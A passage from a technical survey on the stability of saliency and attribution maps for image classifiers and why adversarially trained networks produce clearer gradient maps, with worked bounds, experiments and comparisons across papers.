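‖∇S(x′) − ∇S(x)‖  =  |H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| · ‖w‖
                  ≤  sup|H″| · |w·(x′ − x)| · ‖w‖
                  ≤  sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖
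```

The first inequality follows from the mean value theorem, since the slope H′ can't change by more than its greatest rate of change, sup|H″|, times the distance moved. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, since w·(x′ − x) is at most the product of the lengths of w and x′ − x.

Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, shows how large the bound can be. Its parameter β sets how sharply it bends:

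```
softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))
H′(z)  = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz))
H″(z)  = β / (e^(βz/2) + e^(−βz/2))²
```

The second derivative is largest at z = 0, where it equals β/4. If ‖w‖ = 1 and the input changes by a length of 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 0.025 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 20. At β = 20, the change can come close to this bound. If w·x moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope rises from 0.27 to 0.73, a change of 0.46.

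A change of length 0.1 is tiny for a photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values between 0 and 1, it moves each by about a fifteenth of one brightness step. Ghorbani and colleagues similarly argue that in an image with many values, moving each one slightly in the direction of its weight's sign has effects on the gradient that add up, as the effects on the score do in an ordinary adversarial attack. Consistent with this, the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than the ImageNet ones.

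As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit. A ReLU's slope is constant on either side of zero but jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so an arbitrarily small step across that point can change the gradient by the full length of w. A deep ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. A map's stability therefore depends on how many borders lie near the image and how much the gradient differs across them.

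The one-layer bound leaves something out. The gradient in that model is always a multiple of w, so it can change in length but can't point to different pixels. A map can only move from one object to another if several units combine, as in the max example, which equals x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1). Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound that covers this case. It concerns the direction of the gradient in a deep softplus network, at two images with the same output:

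```
change in direction  ≤  β · C · (distance between the images along
                                 the surface of equal output)
```

The constant C depends on the network's weights, and the theorem holds only if the gradient does not shrink to zero nearby. Two images can be close in straight-line distance but far apart along a strongly curved surface, so the bound allows very different maps for images that look the same.

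Integrated Gradients has a similar one-layer bound, with a second term that doesn't involve curvature. In a linear model, the scores are (x_i − x′_i)·w_i, where x′ is the baseline, so they change a little whenever the input does, even though the model has no curvature.

### Measuring stability

Researchers measure stability in two ways. One, input-side similarity, compares the explanation map of an image with the map of a noisy copy that gets the same prediction. Bhusal and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the image and calculate the structural similarity index of the two maps. This index, also used in the randomization tests, compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

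Relative output stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Writing φ(x) for the map and z(x) for the logits, the definition is:

```
ROS(x) = max over x′ of   ‖ (φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x) ‖
                          ─────────────────────────────
                          max( ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ , ε_min )
```

The maximum runs over images x′ within a small max-norm distance of x that the model assigns to the same class as x. The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower value means a more stable explanation. If a two-pixel map goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the relative changes are −0.2 and 0.2, and their Euclidean norm is 0.28. The ratio is 2.8 if the logits moved by 0.1, and 28 if they moved by 0.01.

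*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) introduced this measure and two others, which replace the change in the logits with the relative change in the input or in the network's internal activations. Percentage changes allow comparison between methods whose scores differ greatly in size. However, a pixel whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.002 has changed by 100%, even though the difference is invisible. A sparse map has many scores near zero, so it can get a poor stability value while its visible part stays the same.

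"Stability" also has an unrelated meaning in this literature. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) treats an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding a few more features doesn't change the prediction. Hard stability requires this for every possible addition, while soft stability measures how often it holds. LIME and SHAP explanations that overlapped heavily had very different soft stability rates when up to two features could be added.

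### Making maps more stable

The remedy that needs the least computation changes only the explanation and leaves the predicting network as it is. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map on a copy of the network in which softplus with β around 1 replaces every ReLU, which takes one forward and one backward pass. This recovered the original maps from manipulated images for all six methods. The smoothed maps were also considerably harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly.

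SmoothGrad protected explanations about as well as replacing ReLU with softplus, but it needed 10 to 50 noisy copies of each input. A proof by Dombrowski and colleagues explains the similarity for a one-layer ReLU network, where averaging the gradient over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version.

Both remedies explain a smoother function than the one used for the prediction. In the max example, softplus with β = 1 gives a gradient of about (0.505, 0.495) at (1, 0.98) and the reverse at (0.98, 1), so the map hardly changes. But the smoothed score is 1.68 instead of 1. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps at small β come to resemble those of LRP and guided backpropagation. Since guided backpropagation maps can look much the same after every weight is randomized, some of the added stability may come from the input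 image rather than the network.

Another option is to smooth the network itself. Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs an early layer's feature maps, then trained the network adversarially. The block improved input-side similarity on all three datasets compared with adversarial training alone. Relative output stability of the gradient maps improved from 13.12 to 11.77 on pictures of clothing and from 2.88 to 2.77 on a ten-class part of ImageNet, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. Ordinarily trained networks still had better values on all three datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66.6% on the ImageNet classes and rose slightly on the other two datasets. The smaller gains may not be real, because the smoothed network's value for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 is 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a difference larger than four of the paper's six improvements.

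A curvature penalty would add the size of the score's second derivatives to the training loss. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the score has over 22 billion second derivatives, so training can only sample them, for example by comparing gradients at two nearby points. In a ReLU network, a direct penalty would also have nothing to reduce, because the second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested limiting a network's nonlinearity during training but did not test the idea.

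Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, tested a form of training meant to make explanation maps robust. Under attack, the map of an ordinary MNIST network kept 57.3% of the pixels in its highest-scoring quarter, while the map of a network trained this way kept over 80%. Adversarial training for robust predictions hardly helped, at 58.5%.

### Maps with a guarantee

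An explanation map that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one. Levine and colleagues therefore designed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which guarantees a minimum overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after a change of limited size to the image. It computes a gradient map for each of many noisy copies of the image and gives the highest-scoring pixels in each map (the top 10%, for example) a 1 and the rest a 0. It then averages these maps, so a pixel's score h is the share of noisy copies in which it is among the highest-scoring pixels.

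Adding noise with standard deviation σ limits how fast this share can change. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, moving the image by a Euclidean distance ρ can't change Φ⁻¹(h) by more than ρ/σ. One pixel may fall by that much while another rises, so pixel i is certain to stay at least as high as pixel j if

```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(h_i) − 2ρ/σ )  ≥  h_j
```

With ρ/σ = 0.1, a pixel with a score of 0.9 stays ahead of every pixel that scores 0.86 or less. At least 60 of the top 100 pixels are guaranteed to remain in the top 100 if the 60th pixel scores far enough above the 140th to stay ahead of it. If fewer than 60 remained, at least 41 newcomers would have entered the top 100. At least one of them would have been ranked 141st or worse and overtaken one of the original top 60, which the condition rules out.

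The guarantee takes a lot of computation because a finite number of noisy copies gives only an estimate of each score. With the usual 50 copies of an ImageNet picture, the uncertainty is ±0.395, so the guarantee would require two scores to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which cuts the uncertainty to ±0.031, but ordinary SmoothGrad still had no useful guarantee.

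Levine and colleagues' ImageNet guarantees also cover only very small changes, up to a distance of ρ = 0.03. That is about the same as changing a single colour value by 8 brightness steps. Changing every value by 8 steps, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, gives a distance of about 12, which is 400 times as large. Against actual attacks on CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of the method beat SmoothGrad but did no better than averaging the squared gradients, which has no useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues also describe a stricter certificate by Lee and colleagues, who calculate how far a ReLU network stays exactly linear around an image. Within that distance, the gradient map doesn't change.

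### Concepts, internal features and training examples

Attributions to training examples can be fragile too. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues applied them to a network that classified roses and sunflowers, and changed 200 test images by up to 8 brightness steps. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased.

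Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to concept-based methods such as TCAV. TCAV's sensitivity is computed from a gradient, so with a concept vector of length 1 it can change by as much as that gradient does, and the curvature bound applies to changes in the activations. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a small change can alter it greatly when they are close to zero. If all 100 zebra photographs have a sensitivity to stripes of 0.001, the score is 1, and a shift of −0.002 in each would make it 0. When the sensitivities are far from zero, the score is very stable because small changes don't flip their signs. Altering one of the 100 photographs can change the score by at most 0.01.

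In a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, a feature's strength changes continuously with the activations. In designs that keep only a fixed number of the largest entries, it can jump. Suppose an autoencoder keeps one entry, and two features have strengths of 0.50 and 0.49. If the second rises by 0.02, it replaces the first in the explanation, much as the gradient switches in the max example. How often this happens in trained autoencoders has to be measured.

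### When the model changes

The survey *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) includes repeatability among the properties of a good explanation, meaning that networks trained on the same data from different random initializations should get similar explanations. This is reasonable if the networks work in similar ways. But if two features carry nearly the same information, one network may rely on the first and another on the second, and faithful explanations should then differ.

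An explanation fails more clearly when it changes although the network's behaviour doesn't. Suppose one network takes pixel values from 0 to 1, and another takes the same values shifted to run from −0.5 to 0.5, with its constant terms adjusted so that every picture gets the same output. The two networks have identical gradients, but gradient times input multiplies them by different pixel values, so a black pixel scores 0 in the first network and usually gets a nonzero score in the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline shifts with the pixels.

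Someone who controls a model can also alter it so that its explanations mislead, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues mathematically.

### Whether explanations ought to be stable

Nielsen and colleagues require every explanation method to be stable, and also expect the explanation map to change when an attack alters the decision. The stability requirement assumes that if a network's output stays the same, the basis for that output does too. The relative output stability metric makes the same assumption, since it penalises any change in the map when the logits stay the same.

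The assumption can be false. In their survey, Jyoti and colleagues show a chest X-ray that a network correctly labels as lung cancer, before and after someone adds watermarks. The label stays the same, but the second explanation map highlights the watermarks. They present this as a map that isn't robust, yet also take it to mean that the network now uses the watermarks. If it does, the second map is right, and a stable map would have hidden the network's use of the watermarks from the doctor, who needs to know about it. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that in their own results the gradient correctly describes the network at both images, and that the network is fragile rather than the gradient.

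Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a method that returns the same map for every image scores perfectly on both kinds of measure. Axioms proposed by Honegger exclude such a method by requiring different inputs to have different explanations. But this requirement also excludes the gradient of a linear model, which is the same for every input and entirely correct.

Still, not every unstable map reveals something important. In the max example, the gradient correctly shows that only the larger feature affects the score for very small changes, but a user who wants to know what produced the score might reasonably expect nearly equal credit. Integrated Gradients with baseline (0,0) gives all the credit to the larger feature, so the credit also switches when the other feature becomes larger. Shapley values are 0.51 and 0.49 at (1, 0.98), and 0.49 and 0.51 at (0.98, 1). They are stable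 without smoothing because they measure the effect of removing a whole feature, which barely differs between the two points.

When the attribution map changes between two images but the prediction doesn't, one can test the network directly by covering the old and new bright regions separately in both images and comparing how far the score falls. If the region that matters to the score has moved with the map, the instability comes from the network, and smoothing the map would hide it. If covering each region has the same effect in both images, the attribution method is responding to something too local for the user's purpose, and a smoothed map or a different method is a better choice.

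## Why adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients

Adversarial training, like smoothing, makes saliency maps less speckled, although nobody designed it to do so. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features a person would look at. The only processing was to clip extreme values and rescale the gradients for display.

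They also attacked both kinds of network with perturbations much larger than those used in adversarial training. Attacks on ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the originals, while attacks on robust networks often produced images that looked like another class. Their explanation is that people don't notice small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore such changes has to rely on features more like those people use.

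This is plausible but doesn't explain how training causes the change, and the resemblance to human vision is limited. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared 18 networks and found that even highly robust ones remain far from human perception. Only the most robust came close, and only for some classes. Training with random noise or with a penalty on large gradients also produces clearer maps, so the effect is not specific to adversarial training. Four more detailed explanations make different assumptions.

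### Input alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compare the saliency map with the image itself. They start with a linear classifier that predicts the sign of a score S:

```
S(x) = w·x

distance to the boundary  =  |w·x| / ‖w‖
input alignment α(x)      =  |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖
```

To flip a linear classifier's prediction, an attacker must add a change r for which w·r cancels w·x. The shortest such change is parallel to w and has length |w·x|/‖w‖. Input alignment is the length of the input's projection onto the direction of its saliency map. It equals the length of the shortest change because a linear classifier's saliency map is ∇S = w. For x = (3, 4), both lengths are 3 if w points along (1, 0), and 5 if w points along x. They can't exceed 5, the length of x. A linear classifier can therefore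 be more robust at x only if its saliency map is more closely aligned with x.

Alignment and distance are no longer equal when the classifier has a constant term. With S(x) = w·x + b, w = (1, 0) and b = 2, the point (3, 4) is 5 from the boundary, but its alignment is still 3. Alignment also depends on how the pixels are coded. With b = 0, subtracting 3 from both inputs moves the point to (0, 1), and the classifier needs a constant of 3 to give the same outputs. The distance is still 3, but the alignment is now 0.

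In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles every score. Any function with this scaling property satisfies S(x) = x·∇S(x), as a linear one does. For a network with constants b_k, Etmann and colleagues prove that

```
S(x) = x·∇S(x) + Σ_k  b_k · ∂S/∂b_k
```

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), used earlier to compare attribution methods, shows both extremes. At (0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (1, 1), so the first term equals the whole output, 0.5. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero and the whole output of 1 comes from the constants.

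With several classes, the distance to the boundary depends on the difference D between the score of the predicted class c and that of its closest rival. If β is the part of D that comes from the constants, then

```
D / ‖∇D‖  ≤  |x·∇D| / ‖∇D‖  +  |β| / ‖∇D‖

          ≤  α(x)  +  ‖x‖ · ‖ ∇D/‖∇D‖ − ∇S_c/‖∇S_c‖ ‖  +  |β| / ‖∇D‖
```

The left side is the exact distance if the network stays linear as far as the boundary. The last line has a middle term because a saliency map shows the gradient of one class score, which may point in a different direction from the gradient of the difference. A larger distance requires a larger right side, but the increase can come from the constants or the mismatch in direction instead of from α(x).

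Etmann and colleagues tested this on sixteen MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet networks. They varied robustness by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, so the experiments don't cover adversarial training itself. Distances found by a strong attack correlated closely with the linear estimate on both datasets. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance. The share of D that came from x·∇D also rose, from about 40% to almost 100%, so the more robust networks behaved more like the linear example.

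On MNIST, alignment rose and then levelled off. The share from x·∇D was close to 100% until the median distance reached about 2.4, then fell quickly below half. After that, additional robustness came with larger constant terms, which don't affect alignment.

For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet in any of the networks. Input alignment therefore doesn't explain why a robust ImageNet network has a clearer map for one photograph than for another. It is also an imperfect measure of clarity, because the map with the highest alignment is a copy of the image, background included. On MNIST, a map can correctly highlight a black area where a stroke would have changed the digit, but those pixels are zero and add nothing to x·∇S.

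### The dual-norm argument

Clear maps often have few bright areas, possibly because of the kind of attack used in training. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε, as in the one-step attack, can lower a linear score w·x by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attack is instead limited to changes of Euclidean length ε or less, the worst change points along −w and lowers the score by ε times the Euclidean length of w. In general, the largest drop in the score is ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·r over all changes r of size at most 1, measured in the norm that limits the attack.

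The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have Euclidean length 1, but their absolute values add up to 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Suppose the four pixels favour the correct class by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on average. The table shows the average score in favour of that class.

| Weights | No attack | Each pixel changes by up to 0.4 | Euclidean limit of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
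| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Only the per-pixel attack reverses the order. Under that attack, a pixel with a positive weight contributes its weight times the difference between its average and ε. Once ε exceeds 0.5, the three weaker pixels can only lower the score, so their best weight is zero. A Euclidean attack reduces both scores equally, so there is no reason to drop the weaker pixels.

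Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective is

```
average loss  +  ε · V_ε(f)  +  λ · (half the sum of squared weights)
```

V_ε measures how far an attacker with budget ε can push the score f towards the wrong class, averaged over the training examples and divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this becomes the average dual norm of the gradient. The theorem concerns what happens as the number of examples n and the width of the hidden layer grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero in proportion to each other. A sequence of optimal networks then has a subsequence that converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, the limit has the smallest value of

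```
average over inputs of ‖∇f(x)‖_dual   +   (λ/ε) · complexity of f
```

where the complexity is the smallest weight penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For per-pixel attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and penalising such a sum is a standard way of getting sparse solutions. Adversarial training thus selects a classifier with sparse gradients from those that fit the data equally well.

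The assumptions are some way from practice:

- The budget vanishes, but slowly enough for the other errors to vanish faster. One permitted choice is ε = n^(−1/3) with as many hidden neurons as examples, so a million examples would need a million neurons and a budget of 0.01.
- The objective equals adversarial training only for certain losses, which don't include the cross-entropy loss in common use. With that loss, the two gave very similar results in experiments.
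- Every point in the input region must have a positive probability density.

The measurements support the argument about norms better than they support the idea that robust maps are very sparse. Lunk and colleagues use Hoyer sparsity, which is 1 for a gradient with one non-zero entry, 0 if all entries have the same size, and unaffected by rescaling. In two-layer networks that separated frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective above. A map of pure Gaussian noise with the same number of values would score about 0.21, so sparsity can't explain much of these maps' clarity.

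In deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial training with larger per-pixel budgets gave higher Hoyer sparsity and smaller sums of absolute gradient entries. Most entries were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero. Euclidean adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also reduced the sums, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell, as the dual-norm argument predicts. Weight decay alone hardly affected sparsity.

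The theory does not cover one result. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured than an ordinary network's, so a clear map is not evidence that the class is in the picture.

### Robust and non-robust features

The dual-norm argument leaves open what the small weights were for. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary networks rely on patterns that really do predict the class but that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, the definitions are:

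```
useful:           average of  y·f(x)  ≥  ρ,                             for some ρ > 0
robustly useful:  average of  [ min over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of  y·f(x + r) ]  ≥  γ,   for some γ > 0
```

A non-robust feature is useful, but an attack can remove or reverse its link to the label. Tsipras and colleagues invented a task with one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. An attack of size 0.06 lowers the strong feature's average y·f(x) only from 0.9 to 0.84, but it lowers each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features are useful but non-robust.

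Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network would output another class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog might get the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. They trained new networks on only these images and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

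| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet with broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learned from the visible content would call a real dog a cat and be wrong. The trained network's correct answers must therefore come from patterns the adversarial changes introduced. Goh found that with random labels, a little accuracy can come from visible features the attack strengthened slightly.

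In a second experiment, the team started from unrelated images and altered each one until a robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy both with and without attacks. Training on images made with an ordinary network gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

On this account, an ordinary network's noisy gradient map is faithful, because it shows patterns that the network uses but people can't recognise. Adversarial training makes the map clearer by stopping the network from using those patterns. Methods that clean up the map without retraining may hide part of what the network relies on.

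Ilyas and colleagues also give a model in which the gradient's direction can be worked out. The two classes are normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ. Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the two inputs are independent, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The gradient is then (1, 10). It points mostly at the second input, where the classes are close together but the noise is small, and it makes an angle of 79° with the line between the class centres. Training against a Euclidean attack leaves μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

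```
Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + ( Σ/λ + Σ²/4 )^(1/2)
```

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ is 0 when there is no attack. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.14, the gradient is about (0.84, 0.73), and the angle shrinks to 35°. The map now gives more weight to the input in which the classes visibly differ. The general theorem covers only the worst case over all directions of μ, and only for sufficiently small Euclidean attacks.

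Several papers dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability non-robust features explain. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, since if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition instead.

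*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the specks in an ordinary map fall on meaningful parts of the image.

The account also doesn't imply that a robust network relies on the object itself. In the horse example, the photographer's watermark is a robust feature if changes of 8 brightness steps can't erase it. An adversarially trained network could rely on the watermark and have a gradient map that shows it clearly.

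### Robustness off the data manifold

Most random arrangements of pixels look nothing like a photograph. Researchers commonly assume that images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Some small changes to an image, such as turning a dog's head slightly, follow this surface, while others lead off it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) argues that clear gradient maps come from a model's low sensitivity to off-manifold changes.

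They split the gradient into a part g_on along the manifold and a part g_off perpendicular to it. If u is a small random change with standard deviation σ in every direction, the output changes by about g·u. The average squared change is σ²‖g‖² for the whole of u and σ²‖g_off‖² for its off-manifold part, so

```
average squared output change, off-manifold part of u       ‖g_off‖²
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────  =  ──────────
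average squared output change, all of u                       ‖g‖²
```

If an ordinary network has g_on = 1 and g_off = 3, the ratio is 0.9 and the map is mostly off-manifold. Reducing g_off to 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.2. Low relative sensitivity off the manifold therefore means that the gradient lies mostly along it, and vice versa. The identity doesn't explain why robust training should reduce g_off first.

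Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of ‖g_on‖² and ‖g_off‖². Reducing g_on makes the network worse at telling training images apart, but reducing g_off does not, because the training images don't vary in those directions. This is exactly true of linear models. If every training example has x2 = 0, the weight on x2 doesn't affect any prediction on the training data. Gradient descent without a penalty leaves that weight at its random starting value, whereas any penalty on the weights shrinks it towards zero. Some of the noise in an ordinary gradient map could similarly be left over from initialization.

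A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor, the part that is statistically independent of the class. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely within the signal. Their hypothesis that robust networks approach this ideal is unproven. The division also isn't always possible, because in a dataset with many varied classes, the background usually gives some information about the class.

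The experiments used four kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10, including Euclidean adversarial training. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, provided an estimate of the manifold's directions. The team measured clarity as the perceptual similarity between the network's gradient and a gradient from an image generator, which points towards more probable images. As they increased the strength of the robust training, three stages appeared:

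- Weakly robust networks were accurate but had unclear maps. With little or no robust training, they were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold.
- At intermediate strength, off-manifold sensitivity had fallen while sensitivity along the manifold was about the same. These networks were accurate and had the clearest maps.
- Excessively robust networks lost sensitivity along the manifold as well. Accuracy dropped steeply and the maps became less clear.

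In a further test, the team added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports the hypothesis about signals, although this distractor is unusually easy to separate from the digit.

### Whether the explanations compete

The table compares the explanations on five observations.

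| Observation | Input alignment | Dual norm | Non-robust features | Off-manifold robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maps look noisy | Only in near-linear networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Euclidean training also makes maps clearer | Only in near-linear networks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparsity rises with per-pixel training but not with Euclidean training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Too much robustness makes maps less clear | No | No | No | Yes |
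| Adversarial examples often fool other networks | No | No | Yes | No |

These explanations are largely compatible. For Euclidean attacks, the dual norm of the gradient is its length, and the off-manifold argument starts from a penalty on that length. The attack norm can then determine how sparse the map is, and the data determine which directions remain in it.

Smaller gradients alone don't make a gradient map clearer. Halving all of a network's logits halves its gradients, for example, but the map looks the same after rescaling for display. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020) separates the damage an attack can do into two parts, one that depends on the size of the gradients and one that depends on their direction. Noack and colleagues conjecture that the direction changes because a network that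 must be both accurate and robust has to reserve its limited sensitivity for features that survive attacks.

The theorem of Lunk and colleagues and the off-manifold argument conflict more in their assumptions than in their conclusions. The theorem requires data everywhere in the input region, so there is no off-manifold direction in its setting, while the off-manifold argument requires nearly all of the region to contain no data.

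There are also two competing explanations for the noise in ordinary maps. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns that help to predict the class, so removing them should reduce accuracy. The noise could instead come from sensitivity to directions in which images don't vary, and removing that sensitivity should leave accuracy unchanged. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that some useful invisible patterns exist, while the intermediate stage on CIFAR-10 suggests that maps can become clearer with little loss of accuracy. Both kinds of noise may be present in the same map. They are hard to separate because an autoencoder that compresses images heavily would probably discard faint but predictive patterns, which would then count as off-manifold in the experiment.

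## What robust training gains and costs in explanations, and whether the reverse holds

A clearer gradient map is easier to look at but isn't necessarily a better explanation. Two comparisons of ordinary and adversarially trained networks show how useful the clearer maps are as explanations. Other researchers have tried the reverse, training a network for better explanations in the hope that it would also become robust.

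### Localization on ImageNet

Nourelahi and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network for each of five architectures, and added two ResNet-50 networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. They applied nine attribution methods:

- **Gradient-based:** the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP.
- **CAM-based:** CAM and Grad-CAM.
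- **Perturbation-based:** LIME, RISE and two mask-learning methods.

For each pair of networks, the team generated explanations for 2,000 images that both classified correctly. They tuned the perturbation methods separately for each network, which made a large difference. One mask-learning method worked best with 400 or 500 search steps on ordinary networks but only 10 on robust ones.

Each table cell lists the value for the ordinary network, then the robust one. The last three columns are averaged over eight attribution methods, leaving out CAM because two of the architectures don't support it. Localization is the share of maps whose box overlaps enough with the box a person drew around the object.

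| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Localization | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55%, 39.83% | 0.2%, 22.3% | 43.8%, 41.8% | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.074, 0.030 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78%, 50.94% | 0.1%, 31.2% | 50.9%, 52.6% | 0.63, 0.43 | 0.073, 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15%, 56.25% | 0.4%, 36.1% | 46.1%, 53.3% | 0.73, 0.50 | 0.108, 0.057 |
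| DenseNet-161 | 77.14%, 66.12% | 0.5%, 41.8% | 45.7%, 52.1% | 0.78, 0.58 | 0.135, 0.054 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.88%, 50.40% | 0.0%, 29.7% | 50.3%, 50.7% | 0.61, 0.34 | 0.086, 0.034 |

Gradient-based methods gave significantly better localization on robust networks than on ordinary ones (p < 0.003), but CAM-based and perturbation-based methods did not. The CAM-based maps looked much the same for both kinds of network on most images. On a random sample that included misclassified images, perturbation-based methods did better on ordinary networks.

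This pattern suggests that robust training mainly removes noise from the gradient. If robust networks relied much more on the object and less on the background, their CAM-based and perturbation-based maps should also have improved. But coarse CAM-based maps could hide a small difference.

Someone who only wants to locate the object can get a larger gain by changing the attribution method than by adversarial training. Localization averaged 62.3% with Grad-CAM and 47.0% with the plain gradient across the ten ordinary and robust networks. Changing the method does not affect the network's accuracy, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 20 points. The drop was smaller in Bunzel's later comparison, which used a different attack norm.

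Ordinary networks scored better on insertion and robust networks scored better on deletion, whichever attribution method produced the maps. Both scores vary with the network's confidence, so they are unsuitable for comparing ordinary and robust networks. ResNet-50's average confidence in the predicted class was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with adversarial training, and across networks the average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score. For a photograph of a pay phone, the ordinary and robust versions of GoogLeNet had nearly identical CAM maps, yet the robust network's map scored better on deletion and the ordinary network's map scored better on insertion.

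The two networks trained on a mixture of images kept the clean accuracy of ordinary training, at 77.3% and 77.0%. Their localization scores were 50.1% and 48.1%, between those of the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend such networks over ordinary ones, but the networks' reported accuracy under attack, 69.0% and 73.6%, is suspiciously high. The attack lowered one network's accuracy by less than 4 points, compared with about 20 for the fully adversarially trained ResNet-50. The attack used only seven steps, and a stronger one might well lower these figures.

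### Sparser maps and worse stability scores

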